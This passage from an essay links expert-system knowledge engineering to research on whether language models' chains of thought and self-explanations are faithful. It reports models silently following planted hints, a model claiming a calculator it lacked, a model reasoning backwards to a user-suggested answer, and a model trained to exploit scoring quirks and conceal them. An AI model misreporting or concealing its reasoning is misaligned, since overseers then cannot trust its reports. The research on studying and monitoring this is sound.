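Many knowledge engineers, like Gruber, came to think they were building a model with the expert rather than transferring the expert's rules. On this view, a knowledge base should be judged by how well it solves the problem.

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN, put this strongly in *Notes on "Heuristic Classification"* (1993). He wanted engineers to regard a knowledge base as a model of some system in the world, such as a patient's body, combined with a procedure for reasoning about it. He thought knowledge itself was a capacity to behave, so no written representation could be knowledge. He also questioned the assumption in Anderson's theory that know-how must have been compiled from rules or other representations.

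His earlier work made the modelling view practical. *Heuristic Classification* (Clancey, 1985) analysed about a dozen programs, including MYCIN, PUFF and GRUNDY, which recommended books as a librarian would, and found that they shared a pattern of reasoning. Each program started with data, grouped it into broader categories, linked those to broad categories of solution, and then narrowed these to a specific solution. The link between the two kinds of category is the heuristic, an uncertain association that leaves out the reasons for it. GRUNDY, for example, inferred that someone who watched no television was probably educated, and that an educated person would probably like books with an intelligent main character.

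An engineer who recognises this pattern knows what to ask. The table shows one of Clancey's examples from MYCIN, with questions an engineer might ask the physician.

| Part of the pattern | Example from MYCIN | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions | Infections, including *E. coli* | Which diagnoses could you end up with? |
| Data | White blood cell count below 2,500 | What do you know about the patient at the start? |
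| Abstraction | The count is low, so the patient's immune defences are weak | What does that result tell you about the patient? |
| Heuristic link | Weak defences suggest a gram-negative infection | What kinds of infection would you suspect in a patient like that? |
| Refinement | *E. coli* is one such infection | How would you decide which of them it is? |

Suppose the physician says only that a low white cell count makes her think of *E. coli*. The engineer can see that she has jumped from the data to one solution, and ask what she infers about the patient from the count. If she says that his defences are weak, the engineer can write a more general rule that also covers patients whose defences are weak for other reasons. The engineer might never have got this rule by asking the physician for her rules.

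The pattern doesn't explain why a heuristic works. One of Clancey's examples is a geologist's rule that wildflowers called goldfields indicate serpentine rock. The rule works because serpentine contains nutrients that help goldfields grow. The geologist may know this and leave it out, or may only have noticed that the two occur together, and the rule works just as well either way.

The pattern also applies only where the program can choose from a list of known solutions, so it doesn't cover tasks like designing a lift, where the engineer has to construct one.

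### Tools that knew what to ask

Some researchers built a pattern of reasoning into the interviewing program. These programs used role-limiting methods, which fix the role that each piece of knowledge can play. Birmingham and Klinker (1993) review six such programs in *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models*.

MOLE built programs that diagnosed faults. It first asked for possible complaints, such as a high flow of fly ash in a coal-burning power plant, then for what could explain each one, and finally for information that would distinguish between the explanations. SALT built programs for design tasks such as configuring lifts. It asked how to calculate each part of the design, what limits applied, and how to fix the design if it broke one of them. In one entry, an expert gave a formula for positioning a lift's doors and explained that they look best in the centre.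 If the expert forgot to say what to do when a limit was broken, SALT could ask, because its method needed an answer.

The results were promising. An engineer using a tool called OPAL encoded the plan for one cancer treatment in about a week, compared with about six weeks by hand. An expert with no programming experience used another tool, BURN, to build a system for estimating a customer's computing needs. CGEN acquired over 5,000 rules about computer design, and the knowledge bases it produced were used to design working machines. But Birmingham and Klinker had each built one of the six tools, so they were not neutral reviewers. OPAL's plans also came from written clinical protocols, so its speed is not evidence that it could uncover tacit knowledge.

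The same fixed method made the tools brittle. They failed on problems that their method could not solve, and it was hard to tell beforehand whether a problem would fit. People doing a job think about its details, which an abstract method leaves out. An expert who has to fill in every blank may also make up an answer for one he has never thought about, a risk the review doesn't discuss.

The KADS project took a more flexible approach, in which engineers wrote a "model of expertise" before they designed the program. Fensel and van Harmelen describe four layers in this model, which roughly held facts about the subject, possible inferences, the order of steps in the task, and the strategy for choosing between approaches. An engineer could use the model to plan a program without being restricted to one tool's questions.

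The modelling view avoids the Dreyfuses' objection, because an engineer can build a useful set of rules even if the expert follows none. But it also means a successful program isn't evidence that its rules state the expert's own know-how.

### What knowledge engineers counted as knowledge

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did extended fieldwork among people who built expert systems. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), she reported that they routinely left things out when describing their own work. They tended to count building systems as real work, but not the meetings and conversations that also took up their time.

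Forsythe thought knowledge engineers looked for explicit knowledge in one person's head and paid less attention to what experts did with colleagues or took for granted. She argued that this approach reflected assumptions about work and knowledge that contributed to the brittleness of expert systems. The engineers described this brittleness as falling off the "knowledge cliff" and saw it as a purely technical problem.

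If Forsythe was right, some knowledge that seemed impossible to elicit was missing because nobody had looked for it, which would make it what Collins calls relational knowledge. Fieldwork can show what engineers overlooked, but not how much better their systems would have been if they hadn't. Roy argues in a student paper, *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, that Forsythe focused too narrowly on the engineers. Any formal notation restricts what people can express in it, so engineers with broader ideas about knowledge might still have left some of it out.

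### Are a language model's valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, uses the history of expert systems to argue that no set of readable rules can capture what a large language model (LLM) does. The core of the paper is a proof by contradiction:

1. Assume that people can fully explain an LLM.
2. Then some set of human-readable rules completely describes its behaviour on every input.
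3. That set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than LLMs.
5. Therefore, the rules can't describe everything the LLM does, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof relies on a hidden premise that no one could ever write an expert system stronger than the existing ones. The fourth step is about every possible set of rules, but the only evidence for it is the sets people have written so far. If somebody found a complete set of rules for an LLM, those rules would be an expert system as strong as the LLM, and the fourth step would be false. Somebody in 1960 could have argued in the same way that no program would ever beat a chess champion, because every program so far had lost to good players.

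Even a sound version of the proof would show only that rules can't cover everything an LLM does. That would not establish the claim in the title, because some of the LLM's valuable abilities might still have simple rules. For example, converting a date from one format to another is useful and easy to explain.

Cheng's second argument, which doesn't depend on history, is that if-then rules can't capture variables that continuously affect each other, however many rules there are. In an ancient Chinese story, for example, Cook Ding cuts up an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, the force of the cut and the wear on the blade, and these also depend on one another. On this view, Collins was wrong to think that people could in principle state bodily skills.

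But rules can contain formulas, and formulas can depend on one another. SALT handled a simple case of this in the 1980s. When two formulas each depended on the other's result, it prompted the expert for a reasonable starting value. LLMs also run on digital computers, which carry out discrete instructions, so a discrete description of an LLM must exist. It may be far too long for anyone to read. Its length would be a real obstacle, but Cheng rejects explanations based on quantity.

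A more modest claim is plausible: many of an LLM's most useful abilities may have no accurate set of rules short enough for a person to understand. Researchers could try to refute this for one ability that expert systems did badly, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They would write readable rules for how an LLM does it, give the rules to people or a simple program without access to the LLM, and compare their answers with the LLM's on new sentences. If the answers matched across a wide range of cases, including the LLM's mistakes, the claim would be false for that ability. Researchers would have to choose the ability in advance, because otherwise a defender of the claim could say that any ability they managed to explain was not one of the most useful.

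Cheng also argues that an LLM can't explain itself, citing Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem is that any consistent formal system capable of enough arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. It doesn't prevent a system from describing itself, and programmers have written many programs that print their own code. An LLM also doesn't have to describe itself completely to give an accurate account of how it did one task.

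## When a language model explains how it does a task, is the explanation true?

A language model's explanation of how it did a task can be accurate, incomplete or wrong, and all three can sound equally convincing. To tell which it is, researchers have to compare the explanation with other evidence of how the model reached its answer. The right comparison depends partly on when the model wrote the explanation.

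### Three kinds of report

Suppose a model reads a set of lung tests and diagnoses emphysema. It may write a chain of thought before it gives the diagnosis. A physician may then ask how it reached that diagnosis, or how it reads lung tests in general.

A model's general description of how it does a task is like the answer an expert gives when an engineer asks for rules. Either can give the textbook method instead of what the expert or model actually does. The risk may be greater with a model, because an expert remembers at least some past cases, whereas a model usually has no record of its earlier conversations.

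An explanation that a model gives after a task resembles a retrospective report, which Ericsson and Simon trusted most when some of the steps were still in the person's short-term memory. A model doesn't forget in the same way, because the question and its answer are still there as text, and processing that text again reproduces the model's original internal calculations. Traces of the method may therefore be available, but the explanation doesn't have to be based on them.

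People who think aloud do about as well as people who work in silence, so their talk is mostly a commentary on thinking that would have happened anyway. A language model's chain of thought looks similar, but at each later step the model can read what it has already written. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares this to solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory is wiped every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add one word, so you have to write down any result you want to build on.

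Working on paper is therefore a closer human counterpart. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 might write down 315 and 450, then add them. The two numbers are part of the calculation, but they don't record how she got them.

Levy and colleagues make the same point with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number is calculated from all the earlier ones. A program that has written 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 can use them to calculate 42, but a reader who sees only the numbers can't be sure what formula it used. The program could even add 10 to each number before writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, which would mislead anyone else who read them but still let the program calculate 42.

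This shows that a text can be useful to a model without explaining anything to a reader, but not that models use private codes in practice. Levy and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not a faithful explanation, but most of the studies they cite found only that particular texts left out or misrepresented something.

### How a model added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds two-digit numbers. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

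The researchers found something different inside the model. One path estimated the size of the answer. It treated the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60, and arrived at a sum of about 92. Another path dealt only with the last digits, where a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (There was also a path of intermediate precision, so two paths is a simplification.)

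To establish this, the researchers first trained a second network to imitate the model's internal calculations. The model's individual units tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the second network used parts that are easier to interpret, called features. The researchers then worked backwards from the answer to find which features had contributed to it. To learn what each feature did, they gave the model all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plotted which ones activated it. For example, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" should respond to both 16 + 29 and 36 + 59.

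The researchers then suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model confidently answered 98. The estimate still kept the answer in the nineties, but the last digit now matched 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, and the researchers warned against reading too much into the exact figures. They also traced the answer in the conversation where they had asked for an explanation, and found the same features. So asking the question in words had not made the model switch to the school method.

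The features only approximate the model. In the largest version the researchers built for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error in reproducing the model's internal values was about 22 per cent, so part of the calculation could be in what the features missed. The method also doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier parts of the text to draw on, and the researchers published cases where it had worked well. The suppression tests are good evidence that both paths exist, but weaker evidence that the model uses nothing else.

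Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral and add using what it calls the "Clock" algorithm. On a ten-hour dial, moving 9 hours on from 6 brings you to 5, the last digit of 6 + 9. Neither this account nor the Anthropic researchers' describes the method children learn at school. The Anthropic researchers thought the two accounts were broadly compatible, though some features they found did not fit the clock.

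The model's explanation was partly right, because 6 + 9 did settle the last digit, but the researchers found no evidence of carrying. In this the model resembles the geologist who answered "why" questions with textbook geology. Anyone who has been to school could have written the same explanation without seeing inside the model, so by Nisbett and Wilson's standard it would not have been evidence of self-knowledge even if it had been correct. "How did you get that?" can also sound like a request to show that the answer is right, which carrying the 1 does.

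The expert probably used the textbook method as a student and lost awareness of it with practice, but the model may never have used the method it described. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations. It learned to add through whatever changes to its weights produced correct answers, and nothing in its training had to connect the two skills.

The researchers used the same technique on three chains of thought. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the trace showed it working out the root of 64, as its text implied. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation. In the third, it needed the same cosine, but the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so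 the model divided 4 by 5 and gave 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other final answers, the model changed its reasoning to reach them, but in the square-root problem it still got 8 for the root of 64 whatever they suggested.

### Planting a hint

Tracing a model's internal calculations takes a lot of work, so most researchers use a simpler test. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a complete chain of thought would mention this.

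Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the cues they planted, such as an answer attributed to an authority, or worked examples in which the correct answer's position followed a pattern. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their chains of thought. Shoppers did much the same when they chose the stockings on the right and gave quality as the reason.

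Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a larger version of this experiment in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models trained to write long chains of thought six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and information the model was not supposed to have. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When training rewarded the models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

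Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. The models were least likely to acknowledge hints that relied on consistency (35.5 per cent) or on agreeing with the user (53.9 per cent).

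These results make it hard to generalize about language models. The percentages also depend on how the cases are classified. Young had earlier classified the same 10,276 cases with three automatic methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.06).

The answer a user normally reads leaves out much more than the chain of thought does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced one of 12 models.

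| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the chain of thought | 55.4% |
| In both | 32.3% |
| Only in the visible answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, someone who read only the answer would have missed an influence that the model had already mentioned.

### Is leaving out a hint the same as misreporting?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses an incomplete report with an unfaithful one. A model does an enormous number of calculations at once, so any readable account has to leave most of them out. A physician who cites the trapped air to explain her diagnosis, without mentioning the referral letter, may be giving a true account of part of her thinking.

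Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models on general-knowledge and reasoning questions. At least 80 per cent of the influenced chains of thought were unfaithful by the hint test. They then checked those texts in other ways. In one check, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots to see whether the answer changed. If it did, the model had been using the text. In another, they adjusted the model's weights to make it unlearn one step of the reasoning, then looked for a change in the answer. For one of the models, more than half of the texts that had failed the hint test passed this check.

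But these checks test only whether the text, or the knowledge in it, affected the answer. A chain of thought could affect the answer and still mislead readers about why the model chose it, as in the cosine example. Zaman and Srivastava found that a chain of thought can carry part of a hint's influence without ever mentioning the hint, for instance by building a case for the answer it suggested.

Their other argument is that models mention hints more often if they get more attempts. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90 per cent for one model, though below 50 per cent for the other two. This sounds better than it is. If each attempt had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention about 90 per cent of the time, because

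1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

Somebody who reads a single explanation would still usually miss the hint. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or marked with black squares. But one of these models could sometimes report the professor's influence, which is useful for an interviewer who can ask repeatedly.

Researchers can't settle the argument by checking the tests against the model's actual reasoning, because they rarely know what it was. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that no gold-standard measure exists when that reasoning is unknown. Some teams have built tasks in which the model's answer reveals which intermediate steps it must have taken. But results from such tasks may not carry over to other tasks and models, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a review of the field.

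### When the model needs its written steps

Another weakness of the hint test is that a model can use a note giving the answer as C without writing any working, so the hint may leave no trace in the text even if the model normally reasons in writing. But when a calculation is too long for the model to do internally, the model has to write down some of the steps to get the result.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several ways that Tamera Lanham and colleagues developed to check whether a model relies on the reasoning it writes. They made the model answer before writing any reasoning, put mistakes into the reasoning, reworded it, or replaced it with filler. If the answer stays the same after the reasoning is deleted or corrupted, the model probably wasn't relying on it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites this work as evidence of unfaithful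 reasoning, especially in larger models. That would make sense if larger models can do more of the work internally. The paper also describes a later finding that some chains of thought are "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the opposite case by giving Gemini models hints that took some work to decode. The models rarely followed these hints without showing it in the text. Dhoot, Hao and Roe repeated the experiment in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) with 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer correctly, along with either a simple or a complex hint. The simple hint stated a wrong answer in the metadata, and the complex hint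 gave an arithmetic rule whose result pointed to a wrong answer.

With simple hints, every model chose the wrong answer more often than with no hint. Models followed the hint without saying so 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose the same answer with no hint, and GPT-5.5 had the largest gap. With complex hints, GPT-5.5's gap fell to 5 points, and most other models' gaps fell close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but it nearly always said so.

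A low rate of silent following doesn't prove that the models would have reported every complex hint they used. They may have failed to decode some hints, or become less likely to follow a hint once they had to reason about it in writing, and Dhoot and colleagues couldn't separate these two explanations. Models also differ in how much they need written steps. Writing made most models much better at multiplying large numbers, but it raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 points.

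The models also tended to write out their reasoning when they didn't need to. Across five types of hint and three levels of difficulty, no model silently followed any type more than 30 per cent of the time, even where it could have decoded the hint without writing. This is encouraging, but it makes the openness a habit that further training could change.

This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses every chain of thought because of the hint tests, but it is less help in finding out how a model makes judgments. Deferring to a user's opinion or being swayed by the first document in a file takes no long calculation, so a model can do either without writing it down. Even when a model has to write out its steps, the text shows only the results it needs later, much like the sums on paper.

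### Do explanations help predict what a model will do?

For explanations addressed to a user, some researchers have tried a more practical test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people, and the models had to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to resign. A second model then predicted the first one's answer for a similar person who differed in one or two respects. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

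(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

The score is the gain in the predicting models' accuracy divided by the largest possible gain. If explanations raised accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the score would be 9 ÷ 30, or 30 per cent. The actual scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, however, all five predicting models were wrong after seeing the explanation. In a dilemma about a runaway car, GPT-5.2 chose to carry straight on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men, contrary to its explanation.

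They also compared each model's explanations with ones written by other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more useful for prediction, even when the other model was stronger. This test is similar to the standard that Nisbett and Wilson set, and the result suggests that models have some privileged access to how they decide.

Improved predictions are weaker evidence that an explanation describes the model's method. An explanation that a patient's age mattered can improve predictions without describing how the model used it, and "I carried the 1" would predict correct sums even if the model added another way. Mayne and colleagues varied the order, so some explanations came before the answer, and the results don't apply only to reports given afterwards.

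*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical and considers it unlikely that self-explanations reflect genuine introspection. It also objects that the same model can give different answers and explanations each time, so a single run is poor evidence either way. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had found that the results depended heavily on the model and the task. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable tests dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

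### False reports and dishonest ones

A model's explanation is false if it doesn't match what produced the answer. A false explanation is dishonest only if the model was trying to mislead by withholding or contradicting information it had. Better questions might bring out information that a model is withholding, but not information it has no access to.

The model's explanation of its addition was false but doesn't seem deceptive, since the researchers found no sign that it could describe its two paths. Its claim about the calculator is worse. The researchers called it "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for whether it is true.

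Another Anthropic experiment comes much closer to dishonesty. Researchers trained a model to exploit supposed quirks in the automatic scoring of its answers, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate and for poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. They also penalised it for mentioning the quirks, and it learned not to reveal them when asked. Features representing the quirks were active in all 100 short conversations they checked. Suppressing these features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. So information about the quirks was present in the model and affected its answers, but training had taught it not to disclose that information.

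Most of the hint results fall between these cases. When a model mentions a hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer, the omission can't be due to a lack of information. But the user asked for an answer, and a short reply may leave out the hint along with the rest of the reasoning. Flat denials are more worrying. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that said they could see no hints in a question while using one to answer it. Even these denials may not be lies, since shoppers also denied the effect of position, and most of them probably believed what they said.

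We can test whether a model has the information by asking for it in a different setting. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines answers that models had reached through a blatantly illogical step without mentioning it. In a separate conversation, each model judged whether its own reasoning contained such a step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found one in all 13 of its answers where people had confirmed the error, while a weaker model, Qwen 72B, found one in 3 out of 10. The paper suggests that the strongest models are aware of making these errors. But Claude also found fault with 40 of its other 56 answers, so much of its success came from flagging most answers. Recognising a bad step later also doesn't show that the model had noticed it while writing.

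## Can a model learn to report its know-how accurately?

Researchers have trained language models to report some facts about themselves fairly accurately. Most of these facts concern a model's dispositions (what it tends to do) rather than its processes (the steps it follows). If a loan officer says he rarely lends to restaurants, he is reporting a disposition, and anyone with a record of his decisions can check it. His claim that he looks at income first and then adjusts for savings describes a process, and is harder to check because the same record may fit several other processes equally well.

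### Habits that nobody had described

Fine-tuning is extra training that adjusts the weights of an existing model. Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), used it to give models habits such as taking risks, with training examples that showed the behaviour but never described it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Betley's team asked one of these models to describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mentions another model, which had learned from examples of insecure code and stated that the code it writes is insecure.

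The models saw no examples of their behaviour when they answered, so they can't have inferred the habit from their earlier choices. But Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that the training may have separately made the model choose risky options and describe itself as risk-seeking.

Later experiments make this explanation more plausible. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports that fine-tuning of this kind can act like a push on the model's internal state that is the same for every input, and that researchers reproduced the full effect by adding a single such push directly. A constant push towards risk could affect both which lottery a model picks and how it describes itself. The self-reports also got worse when the habit appeared only in response to a trigger. This is a problem for knowledge engineers, because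 nearly all the rules they want from experts are conditional.

### Reporting how much each factor counts

Plunkett and colleagues tested a more detailed kind of report. They invented 100 decision-makers, many with names from fiction, and gave each one a type of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat. The options differed on five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100.

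Suppose Macbeth's weight is +60 for natural light and −20 for high ceilings (these numbers are invented, and leave out the other three attributes). On a scale from 0 to 1, one flat scores 0.9 for light and 0.8 for ceiling height, and another scores 0.5 and 0.1. Their values to him are

60 × 0.9 − 20 × 0.8 = 38 and 60 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.1 = 28,

so he chooses the first. The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 such choices for each character. The models saw the options and the choice, but never the weights.

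The researchers then estimated the weights from the models' new choices, as psychologists do when they compare a judge's stated weights with fitted ones. These learned weights correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones. In separate conversations, the models had to say how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The researchers trained the models further on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The table shows the correlations between the weights the models reported and those they used.

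| Situation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, which had seen none of the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after learning from the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row shows that general knowledge of what people like in a flat can't explain the results for the trained characters. The trained models were also about as accurate as the people in Morris and colleagues' study who reported how they chose between homes.

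The last two rows are harder to interpret. For new characters, the models had to rely on their existing ideas about what such a person would prefer, so common sense could have guided both the choices and the reports. Training may have taught the models to express that common sense as numbers on the right scale. The experiment compared each model only with an earlier version of itself, and an outside model with the same common sense might have done equally well.

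Even for the trained characters, the models may have learned facts about Macbeth rather than about themselves. A person who studied 50 of Macbeth's choices could also work out that he likes natural light. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not have been introspecting, and that learning the preferences may have taught the models to report them as a side effect.

The weights also describe a disposition more than a process. They show how the model's choice changes when an attribute changes, but not the order in which the model processes the attributes or how it combines them.

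Models without special training seem less reliable. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compared the attribute that a model named as the reason for its choice with the one that a statistical model identified as most important. The two matched in 61 per cent of cases overall, with a rate of about 70 per cent for policy decisions and 56 per cent for software decisions. Some mismatches occurred when two attributes mattered almost equally, but others occurred when one clearly mattered most.

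### Why one model could report its weights and another could not

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open-weight Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. All the models learned to make the right choices about equally well, but only the largest began to report the new preferences accurately.

Accurate reporting also appeared late in training. At one point in the training of a 32-billion-weight model, its choices correlated 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. After three times as much training, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report. This improvement contrasts with the theory of compilation, which predicts that practice makes a skill harder for human experts to describe.

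Whether a model reports accurately may depend on where it stores what it has learned. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. In the model with accurate reports, the preferences were five or six layers earlier than in the less trained version. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the model that put information into words can use it only if it is available early enough. They tested this on a 14-billion-weight model that normally gave poor reports. Its reports improved markedly when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

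This is good evidence that a model can use know-how well without being able to report it, and that changing where the know-how is stored can make it reportable. The researchers also estimated which parts of a model contributed to its choices and which to its reports. The overlap was 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 with inaccurate ones, on a measure where 1 means an identical pattern. So the accurate reports seem to have drawn partly on the same information as the choices.

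Researchers could then assess a report without knowing the right answer. But all the accurate models in this comparison started from the more thoroughly trained version, and all the inaccurate ones from the less trained version, so some of the difference in overlap may come from the starting point. A stronger test would use the measure to pick out accurate reporters among models that share a starting point.

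### Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

A model might report its dispositions accurately only because it has learned about them from examples. Researchers use the cross-prediction test to check whether it also has privileged access to them. They train two models on the same information about the first model's behaviour, then ask both to predict what the first will do in new situations. If the first model does better, it may be using information about itself that the second lacks.

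Binder, Chua and colleagues introduced this version of the test in *Looking Inward* (2024). Suppose a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask it what the second letter of its completion would be. The correct answer is "u", which the model has to give without writing out any reasoning. Other questions were whether the model would answer with an even number, and whether it would choose the option that made more money.

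Before training, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent on kinds of prompt it had not been trained on. The researchers then trained other models to make the same predictions about GPT-4o.

| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
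| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

A difference in general ability doesn't explain the result, because each model predicted itself better than the other could. More examples of Llama's behaviour didn't help GPT-4o much, and its accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on another model's answers. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

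*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that models can differ in their training data and in what they learn easily. An outsider may therefore fail to predict the target because the two models are very different, and a more similar model might do much better, so the cross-prediction test is most convincing when the outsider resembles the target.

Even a real advantage in predicting its own answers would not show that a model knows how it works. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model silently produces its answer and then reads off the second letter. PUFF's physiologist could also have predicted his own diagnoses better than an outsider, by looking at the measurements and making the diagnosis in his head, without being able to say how he made it.

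This explanation also fits the models' failures. They could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story, and a review or story would take too long to produce silently. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting how they would respond to pressure. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer after a prompt such as "Are you sure?" 74.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same data, correctly predicted Llama's response 76.5 per cent of the time.

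### What later comparisons found

Several studies in 2026 found that models had no clear advantage in predicting their own behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), training made two small models much better at judging claims about their own behaviour, but a different model trained on the same claims did equally well. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) had Llama and Qwen models explain their own and each other's behaviour, and found no consistent benefit from explaining their own.

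*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a similar comparison without that training. When models read a record of their own past behaviour, their predictions of their future behaviour correlated 0.19 with what they did. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the same records and reached 0.28. The models also did no better with their own records than with another model's. Even when they saw the exact questions they would face, the correlation was only 0.24.

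Other studies have found an advantage. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) claims that leading models show privileged access on a new set of tests, though results were uneven across tasks. Mayne and colleagues found an advantage for models' own explanations even in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning first, so the advantage doesn't seem to depend on models seeing their own written reasoning.

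These results may be compatible, because the outsiders had different amounts of evidence. In Mayne's study, they had to explain a model's answer without first studying how that model usually behaved. In the studies that found no advantage, they had either trained on the model's behaviour or read a record of it. A model may therefore explain itself better than an outsider that hasn't studied its behaviour, but not much better than one that has.

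For practical purposes, it may not matter whether a model's accurate answer about itself comes from looking inward or from training examples. Either is useful to a knowledge engineer who wants to know whether the model gives in to pressure. Privileged access matters when there is no record to learn from, for instance when the model will face a kind of case it has never encountered.

### Training models to describe what happens inside them

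In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing models' reports of a process. They used other methods to find out what was happening inside a model, then trained models to give the same answers in words.

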